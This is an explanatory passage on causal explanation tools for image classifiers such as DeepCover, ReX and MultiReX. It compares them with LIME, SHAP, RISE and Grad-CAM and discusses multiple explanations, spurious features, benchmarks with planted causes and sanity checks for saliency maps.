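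ReX repeats the whole search from several random starts, 20 by default, and combines the results. At the end of each search, it divides the responsibility of each final superpixel, or block of pixels, equally among its pixels and adds each share to that pixel's total. A pixel receives 0.0625 from an 8-pixel block with responsibility 1/2, but only 0.0001 from a 10,000-pixel block with responsibility 1. Pixels therefore rank highest mainly when searches from different starts repeatedly narrow down to the same small area. ReX tests whether each block is a cause but never tests the individual pixels inside the final blocks, and a pixel's total is not strictly a degree of responsibility.

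The approach assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible superpixels. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when an important pixel sits among unimportant ones, especially in adversarial images, which someone has altered to fool the network. They report that they did not run into such cases in practice, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object. That argument is reasonable for hats and faces but weaker for evidence spread thinly across the picture, such as a faint texture, since a network might need some of it from every superpixel.

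### A bus with a person in front of it

Chockler and colleagues show how this works on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. The network ResNet50 still labels it "bus". ReX first cuts the image at random and tests combinations of the pieces. Some combinations keep the label and others lose it. ReX subdivides the pieces in those that keep it, and repeats this until the pieces are too small to divide further.

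After one start, the map marks the right general areas crudely, with the edges of the first few rectangles still visible. With more starts, two separate peaks appear, one on each side of the person. After 100 starts, the peak around the rear tyre has become clearly higher than the other, which is still there.

Chockler and colleagues extracted two explanations from the map after 30 starts. One is a single patch around the rear tyre, which is enough for the label by itself. The other is mostly the front tyre, plus a very small rectangle of the rear one, because the front tyre alone is not quite enough. A user who saw only the first explanation might conclude that the network ignores the front of the bus.

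Chockler and colleagues also applied the 2021 version of the method to a photograph of a partly hidden bus, with coarser settings. They stopped subdividing superpixels once the height or width fell below a tenth of the picture's. This allowed only two levels of splitting for this photograph, and they compensated with 50 random starts. After the first start, their map highlighted the front of the bus. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 2021 classifier was a different one, a "compositional" network built to recognize partly hidden objects. Each result describes how one network uses the picture, and another network may use the same kind of picture differently.

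### From a ranking to an explanation

Both tools use the same greedy procedure to turn the ranking into an explanation. The program starts with a completely masked picture and restores one pixel at a time, from the highest-ranked down, without reconsidering earlier choices. It runs the network after each pixel and stops as soon as the network outputs the original label.

The explanation must be sufficient, because the program stops only when the network gives the original label to exactly the pixels in it. This holds even if the ranking is poor, but the program then has to restore more pixels before it can stop, and in the worst case it restores the whole picture. The developers of these tools therefore use the size of the explanation to measure the ranking's quality.

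The result may not be minimal, however. A pixel that the program restored early may turn out to be unnecessary once later pixels are in place. In the cowboy hat picture, the crown, the brim and the face all have a witness-based responsibility of 1/2, so their order in the ranking is arbitrary:

| Order in the ranking | Explanation | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| crown, brim, face | crown and brim | yes |
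| brim, crown, face | crown and brim | yes |
| face first, in either order after it | face | yes |
| crown, face, brim | crown and face | no |
| brim, face, crown | brim and face | no |

Two of the six possible orders give an explanation that includes an unnecessary region. These mixed explanations are also misleading in a way the others aren't, because someone who saw the crown and the face together might think the network had combined them, when the face was enough by itself.

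The papers disagree about whether greedy explanations are minimal. Chockler and colleagues wrote in the revised 2021 paper that removing any pixel from a greedy explanation changes the label. Sun and colleagues had already explained why this can fail, although they thought failure unlikely when the ranking is good. The 2026 paper returns to this more careful position and describes its explanations as sufficient but only approximately minimal. A final pass could mask each pixel of the explanation in turn and drop those that don't affect the label, but none of the printed algorithms includes one.

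Some explanations are nonetheless extremely small. In an example from the ReX documentation, the explanation for a photograph of a ladybird covers 0.0399% of the picture, or 20 pixels at a size of 224 by 224. By default, ReX sets all the other pixels to 0. It also styles the explanation it displays to make it easier to look at, and shows the image that the network actually classified only if the user turns on the "raw" setting. Someone judging from a printed figure whether an explanation makes sense may therefore not be looking at the image that the network classified.

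### How long it takes

In both tools, almost all the computation is running the network on mutants. DeepCover's computation grows in proportion to the number of mutants and the number of pixels. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop but don't report the time per picture.

Chockler and colleagues prove that ReX needs at most on the order of 2^s × n × N runs of the network, where s is the number of superpixels in each split, n the number of pixels and N the number of random starts. With s = 4, n = 50,176 and N = 20, the bound is about 16 million runs, but it assumes that ReX subdivides the whole image down to single pixels. The default pruning makes the number far smaller. If ReX follows one superpixel through seven rounds of 14 tests, each start takes about 100 runs, and 20 starts take about 2,000. DeepCover's test suite is roughly the same size, but its tests are spread evenly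 over the picture, while ReX concentrates its tests on a small part.

The greedy stage adds about 1,500 runs if the program restores one pixel at a time and the explanation covers 3% of the picture. On a server with an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, ReX took about 4 seconds to make a map and about 6 seconds in total. At that rate, checking 1,000 photographs of cowboy hats would take less than two hours, so computing time is not much of an obstacle to analysing many pictures.

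Other tools took a similar amount of time to make a map, about 4 seconds for LIME and about 10 for RISE. Methods that use the network's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output, took about 3 seconds, and Grad-CAM was almost instant. But these tools produce only the map. When Chockler and colleagues ran the greedy stage on Grad-CAM's maps, the total rose to about 4 seconds because the program had to restore more pixels.

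### What other tools rank

LIME, SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM also produce heat maps that can look much like those of DeepCover and ReX, but the numbers behind them mean different things. The table applies the idea behind three of these tools to the 16 mutants of the cowboy hat picture. It counts a kept label as 1 and a lost label as 0, whereas the real tools normally use the network's confidence.

| Score | Face (C) | Crown (A) and brim (B), each | Sky (D) |
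|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCover, with Ochiai | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| ReX, before any subdivision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| LIME, as weights in a linear model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SHAP, as exact Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| RISE, as an average over mutants | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Every method except ReX ranks the face clearly above the hat, as sufficient responsibility did, because the face is enough on its own, while the two parts of the hat work only together. So the network may still use the hat even when such a map highlights the face.

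LIME (2016) ranks regions by their weight in a simplified copy of the network. A separate program first divides the picture into patches of similar colour or texture. LIME then hides different sets of patches, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one, in which each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the score. For the cowboy hat picture, the best-fitting model is 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.75C. It gives the hat alone (A and B) a score of 0.5, but the real classifier keeps the label with full certainty. A sum of fixed amounts can't represent the fact that A and B work only together, or that C makes them unnecessary. A high weight therefore describes the simplified copy, and LIME doesn't check on the network itself whether that patch is enough for the label or whether masking it changes anything. LIME also never subdivides its patches, so if the first division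 is too crude, irrelevant pixels get the same score as relevant ones in the same patch.

SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a yes-or-no label, a region's Shapley value is the probability that it brings the label back when the regions are revealed one at a time in random order. In the six possible orders of crown, brim and face, the face brings the label back four times and the crown and brim once each, which gives the values in the table. Because a Shapley value is an average, it does not identify any particular situation in which the region made the difference. If the network's confidence is used instead of a yes-or-no label, a region can also get a high value by raising the confidence many times without ever deciding the label. Exact values would require testing every combination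 of pixels, so the practical versions approximate them. KernelSHAP uses LIME's framework and GradientSHAP uses gradients. In 2021 Chockler and colleagues argued that ReX's method has an advantage here because it needs only 16 combinations at each split, but that compares an approximation of responsibility with SHAP's worst case, which SHAP's approximations also avoid.

RISE is the tool most similar to DeepCover. It also masks the picture at random, and it scores each pixel by the network's average confidence over the mutants in which that pixel is visible. The sky gets 0.63 in the table because the other regions often keep the label, so a warm colour on the map may mean very little. Sun and colleagues point out that RISE ignores the mutants in which the pixel is masked, while DeepCover counts both kinds, but this makes little difference if every pixel is visible equally often. A pixel with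 a higher average when visible must then have a lower average when masked, so counting the masked cases wouldn't change the order and would only help reduce noise when there are few mutants. A more important limit, which DeepCover's ranking shares, is that a high average over random mutants doesn't show that the pixel made a difference in any specific one of them.

Grad-CAM works inside the network, without masking the image. It uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of features detected in different parts of the picture. In a single backward pass, it calculates how strongly the score for the class responds to small changes in these features, and it highlights the places where the influential features are active. For ResNet50, the grid has only 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a cell that covers the edge of a hat may also cover part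 of a forehead. A high value means that the score is sensitive to features around that place. We can't infer from it what would happen if a whole area, such as a face, were removed, because the calculation only covers very small changes.

A ranking from any of these tools can still lead to a tested explanation, because the greedy procedure accepts any ordering of the pixels. Chockler and colleagues applied it to the maps of every tool in their comparison. An explanation produced from a LIME or Grad-CAM map is exactly as sufficient as one from ReX, since both are tested on the network in the same way. But it will usually contain more pixels, which makes it harder to interpret. If the program had to restore both the hat and the face before the label came back, the result would not show which of the two the network had needed.

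## Can one label rest on several separate pieces of evidence?

DeepCover and ReX normally return one sufficient explanation per picture, which can hide others. For example, VGG19, an older network trained on ImageNet, correctly labels a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". Part of the racket is enough for that label when everything else is masked. The player's shorts alone are also enough, and the two explanations are disjoint, meaning they share no pixels.

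Someone shown only the racket would judge the classification sound, while someone shown only the shorts would group the photograph with the cowboy hat one. The network is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on which explanation the tool found first. For this reason, *I Am Big, You Are Little* does not treat a minimal set of pixels as the only information that matters to a network. The cowboy hat photograph may also have a second explanation.

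### Searching for a second explanation

MultiReX, an extension of ReX also called MultEX, looks for several explanations of the same label. It starts from ReX's responsibility map. Such a map often has more than one peak, as it did for the bus photograph that Chockler and colleagues analysed, and each peak may mark a separate explanation. Most search programs of this type look for the highest peak, but MultiReX also looks for local peaks, including low ones.

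MultiReX searches with a "floodlight", a circle placed at random on the picture. The network is given only the pixels inside the circle. If it still returns the original label, the circle contains a sufficient explanation. If it doesn't, MultiReX enlarges the circle a few times, and if that fails, it shrinks the circle back to its first size and moves it elsewhere. Without the enlarging step, a circle that started too small would fail wherever it was placed.

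A circle that is sufficient for the label usually contains more pixels than necessary, so MultiReX trims it by applying ReX's greedy procedure to only the pixels inside the circle.

In the research, the circle moves by default towards areas with higher average responsibility. In the released program, according to ReX's *Multiple Explanations*, it jumps at random by default, and moving towards higher averages is an option. Random jumps make it easier to reach evidence that ranks low on the map. But MultiReX never restores a pixel whose responsibility is 0, so it can't return evidence that ReX's pruning has dropped from the map. Finding only one explanation therefore doesn't prove that no others exist.

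ReX launches ten floodlights by default, and several may end up on nearly the same pixels. To remove near-duplicates, MultiReX measures the overlap between each pair of explanations, A and B, with the Dice coefficient:

Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of pixels in A, and |A ∩ B| is the number that A and B share. The coefficient is 0 for disjoint explanations and 1 for identical ones. Two explanations of 1,000 pixels each that share 250 have a coefficient of 0.25. The user sets a maximum coefficient, and MultiReX keeps the largest group of explanations in which no pair exceeds it. If several groups tie for largest, it picks the one that covers the smallest area. This selection problem is intractable in general, but ten candidates form only 1,024 groups, which a computer can check almost instantly.

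In an example from the documentation, ReX finds four disjoint explanations for a photograph of a peacock. One of them consists of only a small part of the tail.

### How many explanations can a picture have?

If explanations can overlap without limit, a picture could have an enormous number of them. A sufficient explanation is minimal, so no explanation can contain another. Sperner's theorem, which applies to families of sets with this property, implies that a picture with n pixels can have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) explanations, the number of ways to choose half the pixels. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that number has more than 15,000 digits.

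A simple classifier reaches this limit. Suppose it labels an image "green" whenever at least half the pixels are green, and we give it an entirely green picture. Any half of the pixels is a sufficient explanation, and removing any pixel from that half changes the label. Almost all of these explanations would look the same to a person, and many differ by a single swapped pixel. If we require that they share no pixels, at most two remain.

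Multiple explanations are useful for finding faults only if a person can see that they are different. Limiting their overlap helps but doesn't guarantee this, because two separate patches of racket strings or of a peacock's tail can show the same kind of evidence. In the tennis photograph, the evidence does differ, since one explanation shows the racket and the other shows clothing. MultiReX doesn't identify objects, so it can't make that distinction, and a person still has to look at the explanations it returns.

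### How common are multiple explanations?

The earlier tool for this task is SAG (structured attention graphs). In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for the smallest combinations that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence in the label. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a beam search, which adds one patch at a time and keeps only the few best combinations at each step.

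They ran this search on the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, using a VGG network. For 80% of the pictures, at most ten patches, or about a fifth of the area, were enough. They report an average of about two disjoint explanations per picture, but their own breakdown implies an average closer to 1.2, since their widest search found just one explanation for 79% of pictures.

SAG shows its explanations in a graph, along with the confidence that remains as patches are removed one by one. This seems to help people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 engineering students which of two partly covered versions of a picture would get the higher score for the original label. Students with the graph answered an average of 8.6 out of ten questions correctly, while those with one of two ordinary heat maps averaged 5.4 or 5.3, barely better than guessing. Another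 group, who saw the explanations without the rest of the graph, did significantly worse than those with the full graph, so a list of several explanations may not be enough alone.

MultiReX's developers compared it with an altered version of SAG on 3,923 pictures from ImageNet-mini, a small subset of ImageNet. For VGG19, MultiReX found more than one disjoint explanation for about 96% of the pictures, usually two. The altered SAG did so for 11%.

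They altered SAG because it doesn't check whether the original label still has the highest score. SAG accepts a set of patches as an explanation if the network gives them at least 90% of its original confidence in the label. Suppose a network labels a whole picture "tennis racket" with 40% confidence, and gives a few of its patches 37% for "tennis racket" and 50% for "volleyball". SAG accepts those patches as an explanation for "tennis racket", although the network would label them "volleyball". The altered version excludes such cases, which can arise only when the original confidence is below about 56%. Above that, 90% of the original confidence is more than half, so no other class could score higher.

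SAG also requires high confidence, whereas MultiReX accepts any set of pixels that gets the original label, however low the confidence. So the gap between 96% and 11% partly reflects their different definitions of an explanation.

The 2025 version of the study uses SAG unaltered, which raises its figure for VGG19 to 17%. It also adds three other networks and runs MultiReX a second time with SAG's 90% requirement. These are the shares of ImageNet-mini pictures with more than one disjoint explanation:

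| Network | MultiReX, original label only | MultiReX, label and 90% of confidence | SAG, 90% of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96% | not reported | 17% |
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 98% | 13% | 28% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 31% | 5% | 10% |

The middle columns show that ConvNeXt gave the original label to several separate parts of almost every picture, but MultiReX found more than one part that also kept most of the confidence in only 13% of pictures. Many of the additional explanations are therefore weak evidence, enough to put the label first when the rest of the picture is hidden. Before drawing conclusions from the tennis player's shorts, it would help to know VGG19's confidence when given only the shorts.

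With the same confidence requirement, MultiReX found multiple explanations more often than SAG on ResNet50 but less often on the other two networks. SAG doesn't check for the top label, but that doesn't explain its higher share on ConvNeXt, where 99% of the explanations in the developers' check did get the top label. Each tool evidently misses some explanations, so these shares are probably too low. They also count disjoint sets of pixels regardless of what those pixels show. A picture with two patches of racket strings counts the same as one with a racket and a pair of shorts, so the 96% doesn't measure how often a network has a strange second reason for its label.

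### Some networks add evidence up

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) partly explains the large differences between networks. The study ran SAG's search on 13 networks, with 5,000 ImageNet pictures for each. It distinguishes two ways a network can handle a partly hidden object. A "disjunctive" network can use any of several small combinations of patches, like a logical OR. A "compositional" network adds up evidence from many patches, so losing one lowers its confidence only slightly.

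To measure the second tendency, Jiang and colleagues removed patches from each explanation and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half the original confidence. Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300 such combinations per picture, while VGG19 had 330. Much of the difference came from normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing through a network. When the researchers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization in a version of ConvNeXt, the count fell by almost 80%.

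VGG19 is clearly less compositional than Swin-T, but it doesn't have especially many alternative explanations. It averaged about seven per picture, among the fewest of the 13 networks, and most of these must have overlapped, because seven explanations of seven patches each would fill the entire grid without overlap. Jiang and colleagues also warn that these figures are averages, and that any of the networks may use either strategy on a particular picture. The tennis photograph is therefore poor evidence of how VGG19 generally classifies pictures.

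### What do the shorts prove?

The second explanation shows that VGG19 outputs "tennis racket" when given only those shorts. But the racket was also visible in the original photograph, and part of it was enough for the label, just as either rock would have broken the bottle in the story of Suzy and Billy. The shorts may be one cause of the label, but the racket is evidence that should support it. The explanation therefore doesn't establish that the network labeled the photograph correctly for the wrong reason.

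Calling this photograph a subtle misclassification therefore seems too strong. The shorts instead suggest that VGG19 could mislabel other photographs, particularly those that show similar shorts and no racket. If the shorts are also enough in a full scene, VGG19 will label such a photograph "tennis racket", which is an ordinary error. It should still correctly label a racket lying on a bench, because the racket is enough without the player.

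The prediction about shorts might be wrong. ImageNet has no class for shorts, just as it has none for faces, so "tennis racket" may only be the best available match. In a photograph of a footballer, the ball may give another class a higher score. The explanation also covers only one image, and shorts in another image may have a different colour or shape.

No one appears to have run this test on VGG19, but Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar ran a similar one on a ResNet18 in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021). The network gives a separate yes or no for each kind of object, including tennis rackets. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. About 99% of the COCO photographs with a racket also show a person, so a network could easily learn to rely on the person as a spurious feature for detecting rackets.

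In photographs with both people and rackets, Plumb and colleagues covered the people with grey boxes but left the racket visible. The network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time, so in most of these photographs the visible racket was not enough. The network also did worse without people in unedited photographs, detecting 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without. The second figure may come from a small sample, because COCO has very few rackets without people, and any group that was too small was filled out to at least 30 pictures from Google Images. The gap is still too large to be an accident of sampling.

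One of their examples also shows how a single heat map can mislead. The map for a photograph of a player suggested that the network wasn't relying on the person. But the network stopped detecting a racket when they removed the person, and still detected one when they removed only the racket.

Such false detections were rare in ordinary photographs. When a photograph showed people but no racket, the network correctly answered "no racket" 99.5% of the time. But more than half of COCO's photographs include people, so the mistakes in the other 0.5% of cases made up about 40% of all its errors on rackets. All of its false detections were in photographs with people.

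Going by these figures, the warning about shorts could be hard to confirm. If VGG19 also made this mistake in 0.5% of suitable photographs, someone who tried 100 pictures of people in shorts without rackets would have a 61% chance of seeing no errors. They would need about 600 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

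## Does the ranking find the true cause when it is known?

When DeepCover picks out a face as the explanation for "cowboy hat", the network may have relied on the face, or DeepCover may have picked the wrong pixels. An ordinary photograph can't show which happened, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Sun and colleagues considered this lack of ground truth the biggest challenge in evaluating explanations. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that the problem is worst for spurious features, because the ones a tool most needs to find are those nobody knows about. Researchers therefore plant a cause and check whether the tools find it.

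### Pasted pandas and hidden triggers

Sun and colleagues took the part of a red panda photograph that explains the label "red panda" and pasted it into randomly chosen pictures. Their benchmark consists of 1,000 such pictures that two networks, VGG16 and MobileNet, both labelled "red panda". They reasoned that the cause of the label must lie in the pasted pixels. They compared the pasted region with each tool's highest-ranked pixels, at cut-offs from the top 1% to the whole picture. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.5 when they share two thirds of their pixels.

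In 2021 Chockler and colleagues tested the early version of ReX on the same pictures, which they called "Roaming Panda". The table shows the percentage of pandas that each tool located. Extremal searches for the most effective mask of a given area.

| Tool | IoU of at least 0.5 | At least 0.6 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCover | 76.7 | 54.9 | 9.8 |
| ReX (2021 version) | 72.3 | not reported | not reported |
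| Extremal | 70.7 | 21.5 | 2.2 |
| RISE | 55.8 | 42.9 | 25.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, DeepCover located 44 more pandas than the responsibility method. The early ReX stopped subdividing while its blocks were still fairly large. This may have made it less accurate, but the 2026 paper doesn't repeat the test with finer settings. Grad-CAM's complete failure is odd because, in the 2026 comparison, its explanations for ResNet50 are smaller than those of every tool except ReX. The failure may have more to do with this test than with Grad-CAM in general.

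RISE leads at the strictest threshold, but that column is hard to interpret because a network may need only part of the panda. If the face is enough, an accurate ranking puts the face first but need not put the rest of the animal next, so its IoU with the whole pasted region may never reach 0.7.

The panda is also legitimate evidence for "red panda", whereas the cowboy hat case raises the question of whether a tool can find evidence unrelated to the class. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing this with a version of VGG Face, a face recognition network, that attackers could control through a "Trojan trigger". The network behaves normally until a small square appears in the lower right corner of the picture. The 8% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest had an average IoU of 0.6 with the square, and they located 80% of the triggers at the 0.5 threshold. This is encouraging, although Sun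 and colleagues ran no other tool on the triggers. Attackers also design triggers to override everything else in the picture, and a spurious feature that a network picks up by accident may have a much weaker effect.

### Size and confidence in the 2026 comparison

Most published comparisons use ordinary photographs, where the true cause is unknown, so they measure something else, most often the size of the explanation. On VGG16, DeepCover explained twice as many pictures as Extremal using at most a tenth of the pixels. In their 2026 paper, Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three networks and four datasets.

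Chockler and colleagues also drew insertion and deletion curves, which the developers of RISE introduced. An insertion curve plots the network's confidence in the label as pixels are restored to a blank picture, from the highest-ranked down. A good ranking should raise the confidence quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. A deletion curve plots the confidence as pixels are masked from the full picture in the same order, so a small area is supposed to be better. They divided each curve by the network's confidence on the whole picture, so the area under an insertion curve can exceed 1 if the top-ranked pixels alone give more confidence than the whole picture does.

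These are the averages for ImageNet-mini, with size as a percentage of the picture:

| Tool | ResNet50: size, insertion, deletion | ViT: size, insertion, deletion | ConvNeXt: size, insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3%, 1.11, 0.34 | 16.9%, 0.69, 0.20 | 2.9%, 0.88, 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9%, 1.01, 0.41 | 62.8%, 0.29, 0.25 | 3.4%, 0.86, 0.44 |
| LIME | 6.5%, 0.99, 0.33 | 22.5%, 0.73, 0.17 | 4.9%, 0.82, 0.47 |
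| RISE | 10.3%, 0.89, 0.37 | 33.6%, 0.60, 0.17 | 6.2%, 0.81, 0.51 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6%, 0.65, 0.10 | 38.7%, 0.56, 0.09 | 13.9%, 0.71, 0.17 |

ReX produced the smallest explanations in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. They usually covered 3% to 5% of the picture, but on the vision transformer (ViT) they averaged 14% to 22%. ReX had the best insertion score in seven of the combinations, and LIME had the best in the other five (all four datasets on ViT and one on ConvNeXt). ReX never had the lowest deletion score.

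The size result is solid, but it is weak evidence of whether a ranking is true to the network. Since the greedy procedure makes every tool's explanation sufficient, a smaller one isn't more correct. In the imaginary cowboy hat picture, where the face or the whole hat is enough, a tool that reports the face would beat one that reports the larger hat. A ranking also scores well on both size and insertion if it restores the label quickly from a blank picture, which is the task ReX was built for.

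### Why the developers reject deletion curves

Chockler and colleagues argue that a high deletion score can reflect the picture rather than a bad ranking. On a photograph of a starfish with four separate sufficient explanations, ReX's ranking gets a very good insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, which looks mediocre, because the map has four peaks and masking them all takes a long time. A photograph of a bison with a single peak gets a deletion score of 0.1. In their view, a ranking can get a good deletion score on a picture like the starfish only if it breaks up the other explanations almost at random after removing the first.

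Zhou and colleagues similarly object that when either of two inputs is enough to produce an output, a deletion test wrongly marks the first one removed as useless.

The argument is a convincing warning against comparing deletion scores between pictures, but a weaker reason to ignore them when several tools rank the same pictures for the same network. In the cowboy hat picture, masking the face and then the crown of the hat removes the label after two steps, whereas masking the crown, the brim and then the face takes three. The first order is better at finding what the label depends on, and the deletion curve reflects that. A low deletion score shows that a ranking quickly damages every explanation, but the same ranking can be slow to complete any one of them. GradientSHAP is very good at damaging every explanation quickly but poor at completing one.

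### Avoiding an obstruction

The "photobombing" pictures offer a partial ground truth for the same comparison. Chockler and colleagues added only patches that left the label unchanged and recorded where they were, so a good explanation should avoid the patch. In 2021, more than 60% of the explanations from an early version of ReX avoided it completely, almost 20 percentage points more than for RISE, the next best. DeepCover's explanations were smaller than those of RISE but overlapped the patches much more, so a small explanation is not necessarily accurate.

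In 2026, an average of 97% of a ReX explanation lay outside the patch on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and 96% on ViT. The other tools ranged from 85% to 92%. An explanation can easily miss a small patch by luck, so these figures should be compared with chance. KernelSHAP can serve as the baseline because its insertion and deletion scores on these pictures are nearly equal for each network, as they would be if it ranked the pixels at random. On every network, 92% of its explanations' area lies outside the patch, so the patches probably cover about 8% of a picture. If so, ReX includes about two thirds less of the patch than chance would on ResNet50, and most of the other tools do slightly worse than chance. This doesn't count heavily against those tools, because the patches cover parts of the object, and a tool that roughly locates the object will tend to include them.

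The colour of the patches could make the task easier. In one place the 2026 paper describes them as randomly coloured, and in another as black. If a patch has the same colour as the masking value, restoring its pixels changes nothing, which gives a masking tool no basis for ranking them highly.

### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Two of the datasets, VOC2012 and ECSSD, come with outlines that people drew around the objects. Chockler and colleagues measured what share of each explanation fell inside the outline and treated a higher share as better.

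On VOC2012, ReX scores much higher than the other tools. For ResNet50, 64% of its explanation lies inside the outline, against 32% for the next best tool. On ECSSD, ReX is not the best on any of the three networks. On ResNet50, it scores 62%, against 65% for LIME and 67% for Grad-CAM. On ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM leads ReX by 68% to 57%, and on ViT, LIME is slightly ahead, by 55% to 53%. (The paper's text gives the ViT result as 0.73 against 0.72, but those look like the insertion scores.) ReX still puts fewer pixels outside the outline than Grad-CAM does on ResNet50, roughly 1.6% of the picture against 2.8%, because its explanations are smaller. Most of the other tools score about twice as high on ECSSD as on VOC2012, while ReX scores about the same on both, and it's unclear why.

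More seriously, this measure can penalise a tool for exposing a subtle misclassification. If a network labels cowboy hats by the wearer's face, an accurate explanation would lie entirely outside the outline of the hat and score zero, while a tool that wrongly highlighted the hat would score 100%. On ECSSD, 38% of an average ReX explanation for ResNet50 falls outside the object. Some of those pixels may be mistakes by ReX and some may be background that ResNet50 uses, but the outlines don't show which are which.

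Zhou and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and plausible if it agrees with what people expect. Agreement with human outlines is evidence only of plausibility. Chockler and colleagues defend the outlines as the measure closest to what a person would consider acceptable. This defends plausibility, and it fits badly with their own view that a good explanation should reveal what a model uses even when it isn't intuitive. Faithfulness matters more for finding faults.

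A sufficient explanation is faithful in one sense, because the tool has tested it on the network, but that test doesn't cover the ranking.

### Networks that must use a planted feature

To test faithfulness directly, researchers need a network that relies on a known spurious feature. A network may ignore such a feature even when the training pictures contain it. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. Its creators had assumed that the correct explanation was the background alone, but a network trained on those pictures could also classify them accurately using only the animals.

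They solved this by making the original content useless. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained networks to distinguish pairs of similar species. Before training, they reassigned every label at random, so the birds carried no information about the labels. They then altered only the pictures with the new positive label, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that scores well above 50% on this task must be using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

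For each of these networks, they measured the share of a heat map's total score that fell within the altered region:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in the region / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five tools they tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but a uniform map would have averaged 40% because the altered region covered 40% of the picture on average. In most cases, the share also did not clearly rise as a network became more accurate during training, although the network must have been relying more on the alteration.

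The tools were often better at detecting a watermark that was present than one whose absence was the reason for the label. A network can learn to answer "negative" whenever there is no watermark, and LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily add one. DeepCover and ReX have the same limitation because they too can only remove things from an image. If a network labels even a blank picture "negative", the sufficient explanation is the empty set, which gives the user no hint that a missing watermark is the reason.

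Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before trusting their tool on a real network, by training a network that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the tool highlights it. They didn't test ReX or DeepCover, and apart from the trigger experiment there seem to be no published results for either tool on a network with a planted spurious feature. ReX could be tested this way in about a day on one graphics processor, since it usually takes 6 seconds per picture and there are 200 test pictures for each of the 70 accurate networks.

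Newer benchmarks offer other ways to do it:

- *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants marks in handwritten digits and in medical images from the OpenI collection. Its own method, which looks for edits that change the prediction, locates the marks with an IoU of 0.97 and 0.84. The best competing method that works on the input scores 0.41 and 0.69 lower. The benchmark also includes inputs without a planted feature, on which the method raised no false alarms. The panda and trigger tests have no such control.
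- *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to a growing share of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. As the share grows, the networks increasingly mislabel ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels fall inside the patch.
- *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each rate of planting, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and checks whether the importance that a method gives to real visual concepts falls as the classifier stops using them. For one method on photographs of celebrities, the correlation was −0.84, so it gave the concepts more weight when they mattered less.

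The graded designs seem most useful for ReX, because a spurious feature in a real network is likely to be one of several influences. Datasets for such a test already exist. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses digits and skin images with planted patches, although it does so to repair networks rather than score rankings.

### Can a map ignore the network altogether?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a more basic requirement than accuracy, which is that a heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning disappears. They first replaced the network's trained coefficients with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They then trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

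Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network. Such a map can look convincing because people expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline. The test therefore detects an extreme case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

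Adebayo and colleagues tested no masking tools. Sun and colleagues think DeepCover meets the requirement, because its explanations changed while they trained a network on CIFAR-10. In one case, the explanation for "airplane" moved away from the plane after the tenth round of training. These are only a few examples, and none involves a fully randomised network. Still, DeepCover and ReX are unlikely to fail in this way, because both compute their scores from the labels that the network returns. If the labels for the mutants change, the scores generally change too.

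But passing doesn't show that a map is accurate. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the pictures. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks in which one of several objects determined the label.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

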